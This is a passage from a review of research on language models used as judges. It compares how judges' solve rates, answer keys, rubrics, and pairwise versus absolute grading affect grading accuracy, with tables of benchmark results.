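| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
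| 40–50% | A weaker solver | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

On the harder questions, Qwen3-32B solved 1.5 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B but was no better as a judge. Even at medium difficulty, judges with a solve rate 30 points higher had only about five points more balanced accuracy. The researchers attribute the plateau to even the best judges solving no more than about 60% of the hard questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver model predicts a ten-point gain when the solve rate rises from 40% to 60%. If judges accept coherent wrong answers even to questions they can solve, that would explain the missing gain.

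Results on the easiest questions support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differs by about 0.1. The difference probably comes from how well each model finds flaws in someone else's working.

A stronger judge doesn't always help. GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B were about equally useful for filtering out wrong answers on very easy questions, on very hard ones and on strong models' answers, mainly because neither helped much. In these cases, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 0.1 at most. On reasoning questions answered by a strong model, both rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen2.5-7B did.

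### Other evidence that solving and judging go together

Tan and colleagues tested four models both as solvers and as judges of pairs of answers, and the ranking was the same in both roles. From best to worst, it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, four models is a small sample, and the two rankings did not match in every subject. In coding, Gemini solved 64% of the problems but judged only 26% of the pairs correctly, about what a judge would get by guessing at random in each order of the two answers.

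A second set of pairs used responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy as a judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 53.9%. Each set is especially hard for the model that wrote its responses, but the other three judges also did worse on Claude's pairs, as one would expect if a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see. Part of the drop may come from the second set's larger share of knowledge questions, on which most judges do badly.

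Stephan and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each judge, predicting its judging accuracy from its own solve rate and those of the two models it judged. The solve rates explained at least 85% of the variation in accuracy. But each judge has only three solve rates, one per dataset, so this apparently stronger link mostly reflects how hard the datasets were and how often the judged models were right. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, judged 90% of pairs correctly on primary-school problems and 61% on competition problems.

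In the same data, however, the best solver, Qwen 2.5 72B, was a worse judge than the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. On competition problems with exactly one correct answer, the 14B model judged correctly 80% of the time and the 72B model 70%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of difficulty with KUDGE, a set of judging tasks in Korean and English. The easy tasks use pairs of answers to school and college questions, and the hard tasks use pairs of answers to graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Llama-3.1-405B picked the correct answer in 77% of the easy pairs and 59% of the hard ones. Mistral Large scored 77% and 50%, and Qwen-2-72B scored 75% and 36%.

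Son and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, arguing that a judge must solve a problem to evaluate it. However, a 7.8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in the easy pairs, while GPT-4o wrote those in the hard pairs. The hard pairs therefore had both harder questions and answers from a stronger model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Son and colleagues also tested four reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. The models chose the correct answer in 73% to 81% of the easy pairs but only 10% to 27% of the hard ones. A judge that couldn't solve the questions and guessed would be right about half the time, so something about GPT-4o's wrong answers must have led these models to score them higher.

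### Why the link can look weak

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that solving and judging are only weakly related. They had 11 judges grade single answers from three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. They too found that, across judges, better solvers were usually better judges. They then asked whether judges grade answers more accurately on the questions they can solve themselves.

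On college-level knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-405B had an F1 score of 89% where it had solved the question and 33% where it hadn't, but worse grading may not explain the whole gap. F1 combines the share of correct answers that the judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. It falls when few of the answers are correct, and the judged models also tend to get the questions wrong that the judge can't solve.

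Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation between solving a question and correctly grading the answer to it, controlling for whether the answer was correct. A value of zero means no link. Across the 11 judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On the knowledge questions, all 11 values were between 0.13 and 0.29.

These values are low compared with what the solver model predicts. If half the answers to a set of ten-option questions were correct, a judge that followed the model exactly and solved 60% of the questions, regardless of whether the answer it was grading was correct, would have a partial correlation of about 0.72. The correlation falls short of 1 because such a judge rejects most wrong answers even when its own solution is wrong. The judges in the experiment were evidently doing something other than solving each question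 and checking whether the answer matched their solution.

The judges accepted too many answers. On average, the share that each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Medium 3 rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to knowledge questions that they had solved themselves. A judge that tends to accept answers grades most correct answers correctly, even on questions it can't solve, but it also accepts many wrong answers that it could refute.

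The link became much stronger when the researchers gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. A judge's accuracy became easier to predict from its solve rate, but accuracy didn't always improve. On the knowledge questions, the method beat ordinary grading only for judges that solved more than about half of them, because a judge with a wrong reference rejects correct answers.

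These findings are compatible with those of *Variation in Verification* and Tan and colleagues, which come from comparing different models. Suppose one judge solves 50% of the questions and grades 65% of the answers correctly, while another solves 80% and grades 80% correctly. Each might still be as accurate on the questions it can't solve as on those it can. In that case, a developer could use solve rates to choose a judge but not to decide which of its verdicts to trust.

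Some of the low correlations are also uninformative. Several judges solved almost every primary-school mathematics question, which leaves too few failures for a useful comparison. The remaining dataset consists of writing tasks with human preferences as the key, and it is much less clear what counts as "solving" such a task.

### Checking proofs step by step

A judge has more to check in a proof than in a final answer. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

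The researchers then tested 29 judges. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy on single steps, 0.87, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.71 and Llama-3.3-70B only 0.54. The weaker judges accepted nearly everything. Llama, for example, accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. The ranking roughly followed the judges' ability to solve hard mathematics problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging such proofs may require a minimum level of problem-solving ability.

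In *Variation in Verification*, by contrast, hard questions mainly led judges to reject correct answers. The type of answer may explain the difference. If an answer ends in a number, a judge that can't solve the problem still produces its own number and rejects the answer because the two differ. Most of these proofs have no short result to compare, so a judge that can't follow the argument finds no error and accepts it. The three models that wrote the proofs are also strong, which would make their errors harder to find.

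In the proofs, the judged model's strength did affect how easily judges detected its errors. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all found errors easiest to detect in proofs by Claude, the weakest of the three at writing them, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models check their own proofs. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving, and that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

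The comparison doesn't show that these models could judge proofs far beyond their own ability. A judge that accepts every step without checking is right whenever the step is correct, so its score equals the model's solve rate. These models beat that score when grading their own steps, but doing so only requires that most of the steps a model rejects are wrong.

### Recognising facts

The best evidence that judging can be easier than solving comes from tests on simple facts. Davidson and colleagues found that small models learn to recognise invented facts before they can recall them. They also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts, asking for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Share prices get the most coverage on the web and lottery numbers the least.

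For games around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.84, above the solver model's ceiling of 0.75 for a judge with c = 0.5. The 80% true positive rate is enough to contradict that model, in which the true positive rate can't exceed the solve rate, here 50%.

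This advantage depends on how much the model has read about a fact. A model that has read very little can neither recall nor recognise the fact, and one that has read plenty can do both, so the gap appears in between. In the experiments with invented facts, the gap also reopened after training on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition. Smaller versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps than the full models, and they kept more of the full models' ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones.

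Judges also find plausible wrong answers harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular position in the US music charts in a given week. The models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held that position a week earlier or later. Errors in real answers are often plausible in this way, so tests with arbitrary wrong answers can overstate how accurate a judge will be.

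A judge also has to notice which fact to check. Son and colleagues had a person insert false statements into good answers to questions mostly about Korean culture, and kept 54 answers in which all three reviewers recognised the falsehood. Grading the answers one at a time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each mentioned the error in only 9. Of the 34 cases where a small change of wording made the answer false, GPT-4o caught one and Claude none. Son and colleagues asked the judges to grade the whole answer, whereas Davidson and colleagues asked about a single fact.

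### Judges that reason at length

Most judges in *Variation in Verification* write a short explanation before the verdict. The paper also repeated its main tests with two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, which work through a problem at much greater length first. With these judges, hard questions still lowered the true positive rate, but they lowered the true negative rate too. As the judged models got stronger, their errors still became harder to detect, but the true negative rate fell less than it did with ordinary judges.

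More reasoning helps where a judge can work out the answer. On the olympiad proofs, Pandit and colleagues scored judges by the harmonic mean of their true positive and true negative rates, which is low if either rate is low. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 0.61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved the score.

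In the test by Tan and colleagues, moving o3-mini from low to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 69% to 90% on reasoning questions and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. Davidson and colleagues found no meaningful overall gain from more reasoning when GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 checked facts. With more reasoning, the GPT 5.4 models accepted both true and false statements more often, while Gemini 3 accepted statements less often.

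GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 are the newest models in these comparisons, but Davidson and colleagues tested them only on single facts. For mathematics, the strongest judges are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and they still had the most trouble with errors made by a strong model. Newer models may have less trouble with such errors, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on long proofs than it would have by accepting every proof, which suggests that greater capability does not automatically solve the problem.

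## Experiments that give the judge an answer key or a rubric

With a correct answer key, a judge can compare answers instead of solving the question, so its competence c drops out of the solver model. If the judge recognises a matching answer with probability m, and mistakes a different answer for a match with probability f, then

balanced accuracy = ½(1 + m − f)

With an answer key, a hard question can be as easy to grade as an easy one, as long as the answers are equally easy to compare. The judge still has to be capable enough to find the final answer in a long response and recognise that "four-fifths" and "0.8" are the same.

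### Judges that cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared judges on questions the judges could and could not answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer. Five of the models then acted as judges with no key, with their own answer as the key, or with a human-written key.

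The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the judges on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Kappa measures agreement with the human markers, corrected for chance, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No key | Own answer as key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
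| Phi 4 (14B) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a key, agreement was much lower on the questions a judge couldn't answer. The human key restored most of the agreement on the same questions, so the judges' main problem was that they didn't know the answer. Those questions are probably harder for the other models too, which could also have lowered agreement by making their wrong answers harder to spot. A judge's own answer could not replace the human key on questions the judge had got wrong.

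A good key could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with a human key on the questions it could not answer itself. GPT-4o, on the questions it could not answer, scored 0.30 with no key and 0.16 with its own wrong answer as the key. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two sets of questions differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen with a key could beat GPT-4o without one on the same set of answers.

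### How much judge capability a key can replace

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compared giving the judge an answer key with giving it other kinds of help. The study used 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices was, and computed the keys from a database of 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered each question in six set-ups. In one it worked from memory, in four it searched research papers, and in the last it could also query the database. Only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct.

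The three judges saw the answer with the answer key, with the passages and database queries behind it, or with neither. Balanced accuracy here is calculated from the two error rates.

| Judge | Help | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.79 |
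| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.60 |

The two small judges accepted about half of the wrong answers when they had no answer key. With the key, both were more accurate than Opus was without it. The retrieved material did not help Opus, because eight passages are not enough to determine a median taken over hundreds of papers. Opus's raw agreement with the key was 84.9% when it couldn't see the key, but rejecting every answer would have scored 79.6%.

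The errors also fell unevenly across the six set-ups, so they distorted the ranking. Without a key, both small judges ranked the memory-only version first, although just 4.2% of its answers were correct. Opus without a key accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the version that queried the database, compared with 6% to 11% from the versions that only searched papers. It put the database version's accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. One model wrote all the answers, so a stronger author can't explain the difference. A figure calculated from a database may look more convincing, even when the query was wrong. With the key, Opus accepted 0.8% of the database version's wrong answers.

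Answer keys help even judges that do no visible reasoning. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a yes/no or multiple-choice question without writing any text. The 4-billion-parameter Kev-4B picked the correct response in 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Its accuracy rose to 88.0% when it only had to check whether each response agreed with a short answer that GPT-5.6 had written for the question. With these keys, the small models were in effect passing on GPT-5.6's solutions, and 11 of the 14 reached between 90.3% and 93.4%, close to the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 achieved when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning switched on.

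The key also made style matter less. On a test that varies how elaborate the answers are, Kev-4B without a key was 26.0 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate, and adding a key eliminated this gap.

The money saved by using an answer key depends on how many responses are graded with it. With two responses per question, grading with Kev-4B and a key written by GPT-5.6 cost about two-thirds as much as having GPT-5.6 judge directly, and almost all of that cost came from writing the key. With sixteen responses per question, grading with a key and a decision model called Jev cost about a sixteenth as much.

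### Which part of a rubric matters

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used rubrics that contained marking criteria and, where one existed, an official answer. The 24 open-ended questions came from Taiwanese national exams in eight subjects. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the rubrics from the exam boards' documents. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range one, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each. These six configurations then graded every answer three times.

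Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Using more reasoning to answer raised Luna's marks by up to 0.143 of full marks, but using more reasoning to judge changed the marks given by at most 0.006. The more expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones. The 95.6% probably overstates how well the judges distinguished between answers to the same question, because the calculation pools easy and hard questions.

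Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric removed. Reliability, the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither the answer nor the criteria. So the criteria didn't measurably improve reliability once the judges had the official answer.

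When the judges had neither an answer key nor a rubric, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks, and judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original scores. The judges' scores still separated the six answers as well as before on one mathematics and one civics question, which they could work out for themselves. But on questions they could check only against the key, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

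The experiment is small, and three of the 12 regraded questions were essays with no official answer, which leaves nine that test the key. No human graded the answers, so the reliability figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. Lin checked the judges with a blank answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990 of full marks, but these are the easiest cases to grade. The essays all got nearly the same marks whatever guidance the judges had. They may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Luna and Sonnet 5 are weak only compared with the larger models in their families, so the result may not extend to judges as small as Qwen3-8B.

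### Difficulty with and without a key

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) varied both task difficulty and the judges' access to an answer key in the same experiment. Five models planned the series of software calls needed to carry out office requests. The researchers made the requests harder by wording them more vaguely, without changing the correct series of calls. Six judges scored the plans on four criteria, such as whether a plan used the right tools in the right order, and the researchers compared these scores with those of a program that had the correct plan. In a check of 120 hard cases, the program agreed with a human 92.7% of the time.

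Agreement between judge and program fell from easy to hard requests for every combination of judge and judged model, and the drop was about 1.5 times as large without a key. For example, when the open model QwQ-32B judged plans by Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell from 94.2% to 84.1% with a key and from 91.2% to 76.6% without one. One possible reason agreement still fell with a key is that a vague request allows several sensible plans, while the key contains only one.

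On hard requests without a key, the six judges' agreement rates were within about four points of one another for any given judged model, even though the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues conclude that the task sets a limit that a more capable judge can't exceed. But the rates may instead have been similar because the judges seldom deducted marks. Without a key, the prompt made full marks the default, and a judge that gives everything full marks has an agreement rate exactly equal to the judged model's own score. Agreement did vary with the judged model, from about 70% for the weakest to about 84% for Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers made half marks the default, agreement rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest judged models, but by at most one point for the others.

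An answer key lowered average agreement for two strong judges, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers think these judges followed the key too literally and penalised plans that took the same steps in a different but equally valid order. But when they gave Gemini a key from an unrelated task, its agreement on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right key. A judge that followed the key literally should have done far worse with the wrong one. Perhaps having any key at all made Gemini stricter.

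### Matching as a skill of its own

Matching an answer to a key also takes some capability. In the solar-cell experiment, Opus accepted 0.1% of wrong answers when given the key, while Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0%. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from an online forum, using answers confirmed by each puzzle's author. A program accepted literal matches first, so the judges had to grade answers worded differently from the key. Three strong judges agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts. On answers from open models, Llama-3.1-8B gave scores 14 points higher than the strong judge Claude Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B gave scores 8 points lower. Llama was equally lenient, and Qwen equally strict, towards every family of models it graded.

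A more knowledgeable judge isn't always better at matching answers to a key, because it may rely on its own knowledge instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the new keys. With randomly chosen wrong keys to science questions, GPT-4o followed the key in 49.8% of cases, down from 98.5% with the original keys. Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the new key. But the drop almost vanished when the new key agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, so the judges were able to match answers to a key but were using their own knowledge over it.

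Larger models did not consistently follow the answer key better than smaller ones, but reasoning helped. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on these questions, while the version that reasons at length lost 13.8 and GPT-5 lost 2.3.

Random replacements are often absurd, such as an unrelated person's name in place of a footballer's, and overruling an absurd key may be sensible. GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on the science questions when the wrong keys were plausible, compared with 48.7 when they were random. Overruling the key does harm when the key is right and the judge is confidently wrong or out of date. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.83 on finance and reasoning questions that it had answered wrongly suggests that judges usually accept a correct key, at least when it comes with a full worked solution.

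### Wrong keys, partial keys and open-ended tasks

Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 of the original keys to MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, which GPT-4 wrote, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. They also tested the effect of wrong keys, which they made by editing correct solutions to end in a wrong answer. Averaged over the five judges, kappa fell from 0.46 with no key to 0.21 with an edited key. It was 0.50 with a key from a different question, which the judges could evidently ignore.

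An incomplete key usually makes a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference list was incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence of a correct answer, but a mismatch was weaker evidence of a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of their puzzles have more than one valid answer.

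An incomplete key can also make judges too lenient. The first version of the puzzle keys sometimes contained only one step of the solution, and the judges accepted partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Replacing these with complete keys lowered the stronger models' scores by up to 2.8 points.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows most clearly how questions with one correct answer differ from tasks with many. On factual questions, a reference answer raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, though partly because correct answers repeated the reference. The judge also looked for factual errors in summaries of articles. Its balanced accuracy was 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.552 with a reference summary added, and 0.769 with the article added instead. Even a good reference summary leaves out most of the article, so a judge that treats it as an answer key will reject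 true statements that it omits.

Kev-4B had the same problem when it chose the best of four responses to requests with precise instructions. An instruction might, for example, forbid a certain letter, and a reference answer doesn't show whether a response obeys it. Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference answer, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 50% of the time with a checklist of yes/no questions about each response.

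A reference can still help with open-ended tasks if the judge treats it as an example rather than the only correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 fairly small judges compare pairs of responses to instructions, including requests for summaries. The judges agreed with human choices 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a GPT-4o response as a reference and detailed advice on how to use it. With older prompts that supplied the same kind of reference but little advice, they agreed 74.0% and 74.8% of the time.

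### Who has to write the key

Whoever writes the answer key has to be able to solve the question, because the judge relies on the key instead of solving it. The writer can be a person, as in the finance questions, or a stronger model, as when GPT-5.6 wrote keys for the decision models. Whether the key is correct matters more than who wrote it. On questions that experts confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found that its answers worked nearly as well as human-written keys, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Checking a model's answer may take less work than writing one from scratch, but someone still has to be able to tell whether it is right.

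To help the judge, an answer key also has to contain something the judge doesn't already know. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, references written by GPT-4o improved the weaker judges, while GPT-4o benefited from references written by people.

Rubrics can help judges on open-ended tasks, especially when humans write them. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 judged 38.8% of comparisons correctly without a rubric and 57.8% with its own. Judges scored about 26 points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own, and the gain was similar for small and frontier models. Even the strongest judges were better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. On questions with a definite answer, a model's rubric can lower accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's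 accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

An answer key makes up for a judge being weaker than the model it grades only when someone else can supply the answer. If that model is the most capable available and the question is beyond human experts, no model or person can reliably write the key by solving the question. Some keys come from other sources: a puzzle's author knows the answer because they built the puzzle around it, and Han and colleagues could calculate their answers from recorded measurements. These methods work only for questions that someone built from a known answer or that existing data can settle, which excludes most new research.

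## Experiments comparing pairwise and absolute grading

When nobody can write an answer key, a developer can still try to make judging easier by showing the judge two answers and asking which is better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they rate one thing by itself. The same may be true of LLM judges, but the solver model does not predict it.

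### What comparison could add

In the solver model, a judge that compares two answers works out its own solution and picks the answer that matches it. If neither matches, it guesses. With competence c and shared-error rate ρ, it picks the correct answer with probability

c + ½(1 − c − ρ) = ½(1 + c − ρ)

This equals the judge's AUC when it grades the answers separately, so seeing two answers at once doesn't help a judge of this kind. Any advantage of pairwise grading must come from something the solver model leaves out.

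One possible reason pairwise grading can be more accurate is that a judge's leniency varies between questions. Suppose a judge always scores the correct answer two points above the wrong one, but gives 9 and 7 on one question and 6 and 4 on another. With a pass mark of 6.5, it accepts both answers to the first question and rejects both answers to the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If it instead compares the two answers to each question, its leniency affects both equally, and it picks the correct answer both times.

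This also works when the judge grades the answers separately, because a developer can compare the 9 with the 7 afterwards. Seeing both answers together helps when separate scores would hide the difference, for example because the judge can only grade answers "right" or "wrong", or gives both full marks. It also helps when leniency changes from one grading to the next. Suppose a judge would give one answer 7 and another 6, but adds either 0 or 2 points at random each time it grades. Grading separately, it gets the order wrong in one case out of four, when the better answer gets 7 and the worse one gets 8. In a single comparison, the same shift applies to both answers, so the order is always right.

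A judge comparing two answers can also use their disagreement as a clue. If one answer totals a bookshop bill at $280 and the other totals the same bill at $295, at least one must be wrong, and the judge can look for the line where they diverge.

The remaining possibility is averaging over many comparisons. Bradley–Terry scores give each model i a strength θᵢ and assume that its answer beats model j's with probability

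P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the stronger side 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A program then finds the strengths that make the judge's verdicts most likely. Elo ratings, best known from chess, approximate this fit by updating after every comparison.

But averaging also helps absolute grading. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time when exactly one of the two is correct, and guesses otherwise. If one model solves 70% of the questions and another 60%, the first wins 53% of the comparisons and the second 47%. The ten-point lead shrinks to six points, as it does with absolute grading at a TPR and TNR of 80%. Pairwise comparison does provide more verdicts, since 11 models give 55 pairs per question but only 11 answers to grade. The extra verdicts reduce random error but not bias, such as a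 judge's preference for one model's style.

### Ranking models on questions the judge can't answer

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether pairwise comparisons can rank models by accuracy when the judge has no answer key. They took five benchmarks with known answers, made the multiple-choice questions open-ended, and collected answers from 10 to 27 models on each benchmark. A judge either compared two answers and picked the one it was more confident in, or graded each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Remeli and Hardt then measured the share of model pairs that each method ranked in the wrong order, which would be half for a random ranking.

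With the small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, comparison misordered 6% to 9% of model pairs on four of the benchmarks. The fifth, SimpleQA, asks short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of them correctly, fewer than almost all of the 11 models it judged. On this benchmark, comparison misordered 20% of the model pairs (11 of 55), and direct grading misordered 38.2% (21 of 55). Under the solver model, the judge's AUC could be no higher than about 0.52, so the judge must have been using more than its own solutions.

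The table shows the results on SimpleQA for all five judges. Most of the percentages are calculated from the rank correlations in the paper.

| Judge | Solve rate on SimpleQA | Misordered by comparison | Misordered by direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

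o3, a strong judge for this task, did better with direct grading than with comparison. Of the four weak judges, three did better with comparison, but for gpt-oss-120b the difference was about one pair of models.

The result for phi-4 stems from how it graded non-answers. Some models, especially Anthropic's, often declined to answer, and the accuracy ranking didn't count this against them. As a direct judge, phi-4 marked 76.7% of these non-answers as incorrect, which pushed the more cautious models down its ranking. The pairwise comparisons left out non-answers, so phi-4 could not make this mistake there. This difference in set-up may also explain part of the advantage for gpt-oss-20b.

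The exception, gemma-3-27b, accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, even though the best models in the test were right only about half the time. It rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models, but only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt say that its errors happened to line up with the true ranking and do not make it a good judge. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because leniency that is equal for every model doesn't change their order. Direct grading can therefore also benefit from errors cancelling out, as long as the judge rejects enough answers to show a difference.

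On the other four benchmarks, whether comparison helped did not seem to depend only on how weak the judge was for the task. gpt-oss-20b ranked models slightly better with direct grading on all four, while comparison was better for phi-4 on all four and for gemma-3-27b on three. The latter two judges don't reason at length before answering, and the direct-grading prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation. Perhaps comparison mainly helps judges that have no chance to work out a solution first.

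### Repeated text as a clue

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose for reasons other than correctness. The more accurate model still tended to win these comparisons. A ranking based only on them misordered 16% of model pairs, compared with about 10% for a ranking based on all comparisons. Adjusting the scores for answer length and formatting, or for the judge's preference for its own model family, made little difference.

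One clue was repetition. Some models keep writing after their final answer, either repeating it or inventing further questions and answering those. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, an LLM flagged such text in 65% of answers. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

Remeli and Hardt tested whether repetition causes judges to prefer the other answer. They took 500 pairs in which neither answer was repetitive and appended three copies of the question and answer to one of the answers. Before the change, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the repetition was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the effect was close to zero, so o3 seems to rely on repetition mainly when correctness doesn't distinguish the answers.

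Repetition does indicate a weak model, so using it made the rankings more accurate. But it is weak evidence of whether a particular answer is correct, and it will be less useful among newer models, which rarely fail to end their answers. The bias towards stronger models that Stephan and colleagues found similarly helps a judge rank models but makes it worse at choosing between answers.

### Choosing the better of two answers

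Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, compared pairwise and absolute grading on individual answers. They wrote 403 conversations in which an assistant must decide what to do with something the user said earlier. In one, a user insists on a fully online college course, but later gets more regular working hours and accepts a mix of online and classroom teaching. The good response uses the newer preference, while the flawed one still filters for online courses. The researchers kept the two responses otherwise as similar as possible.

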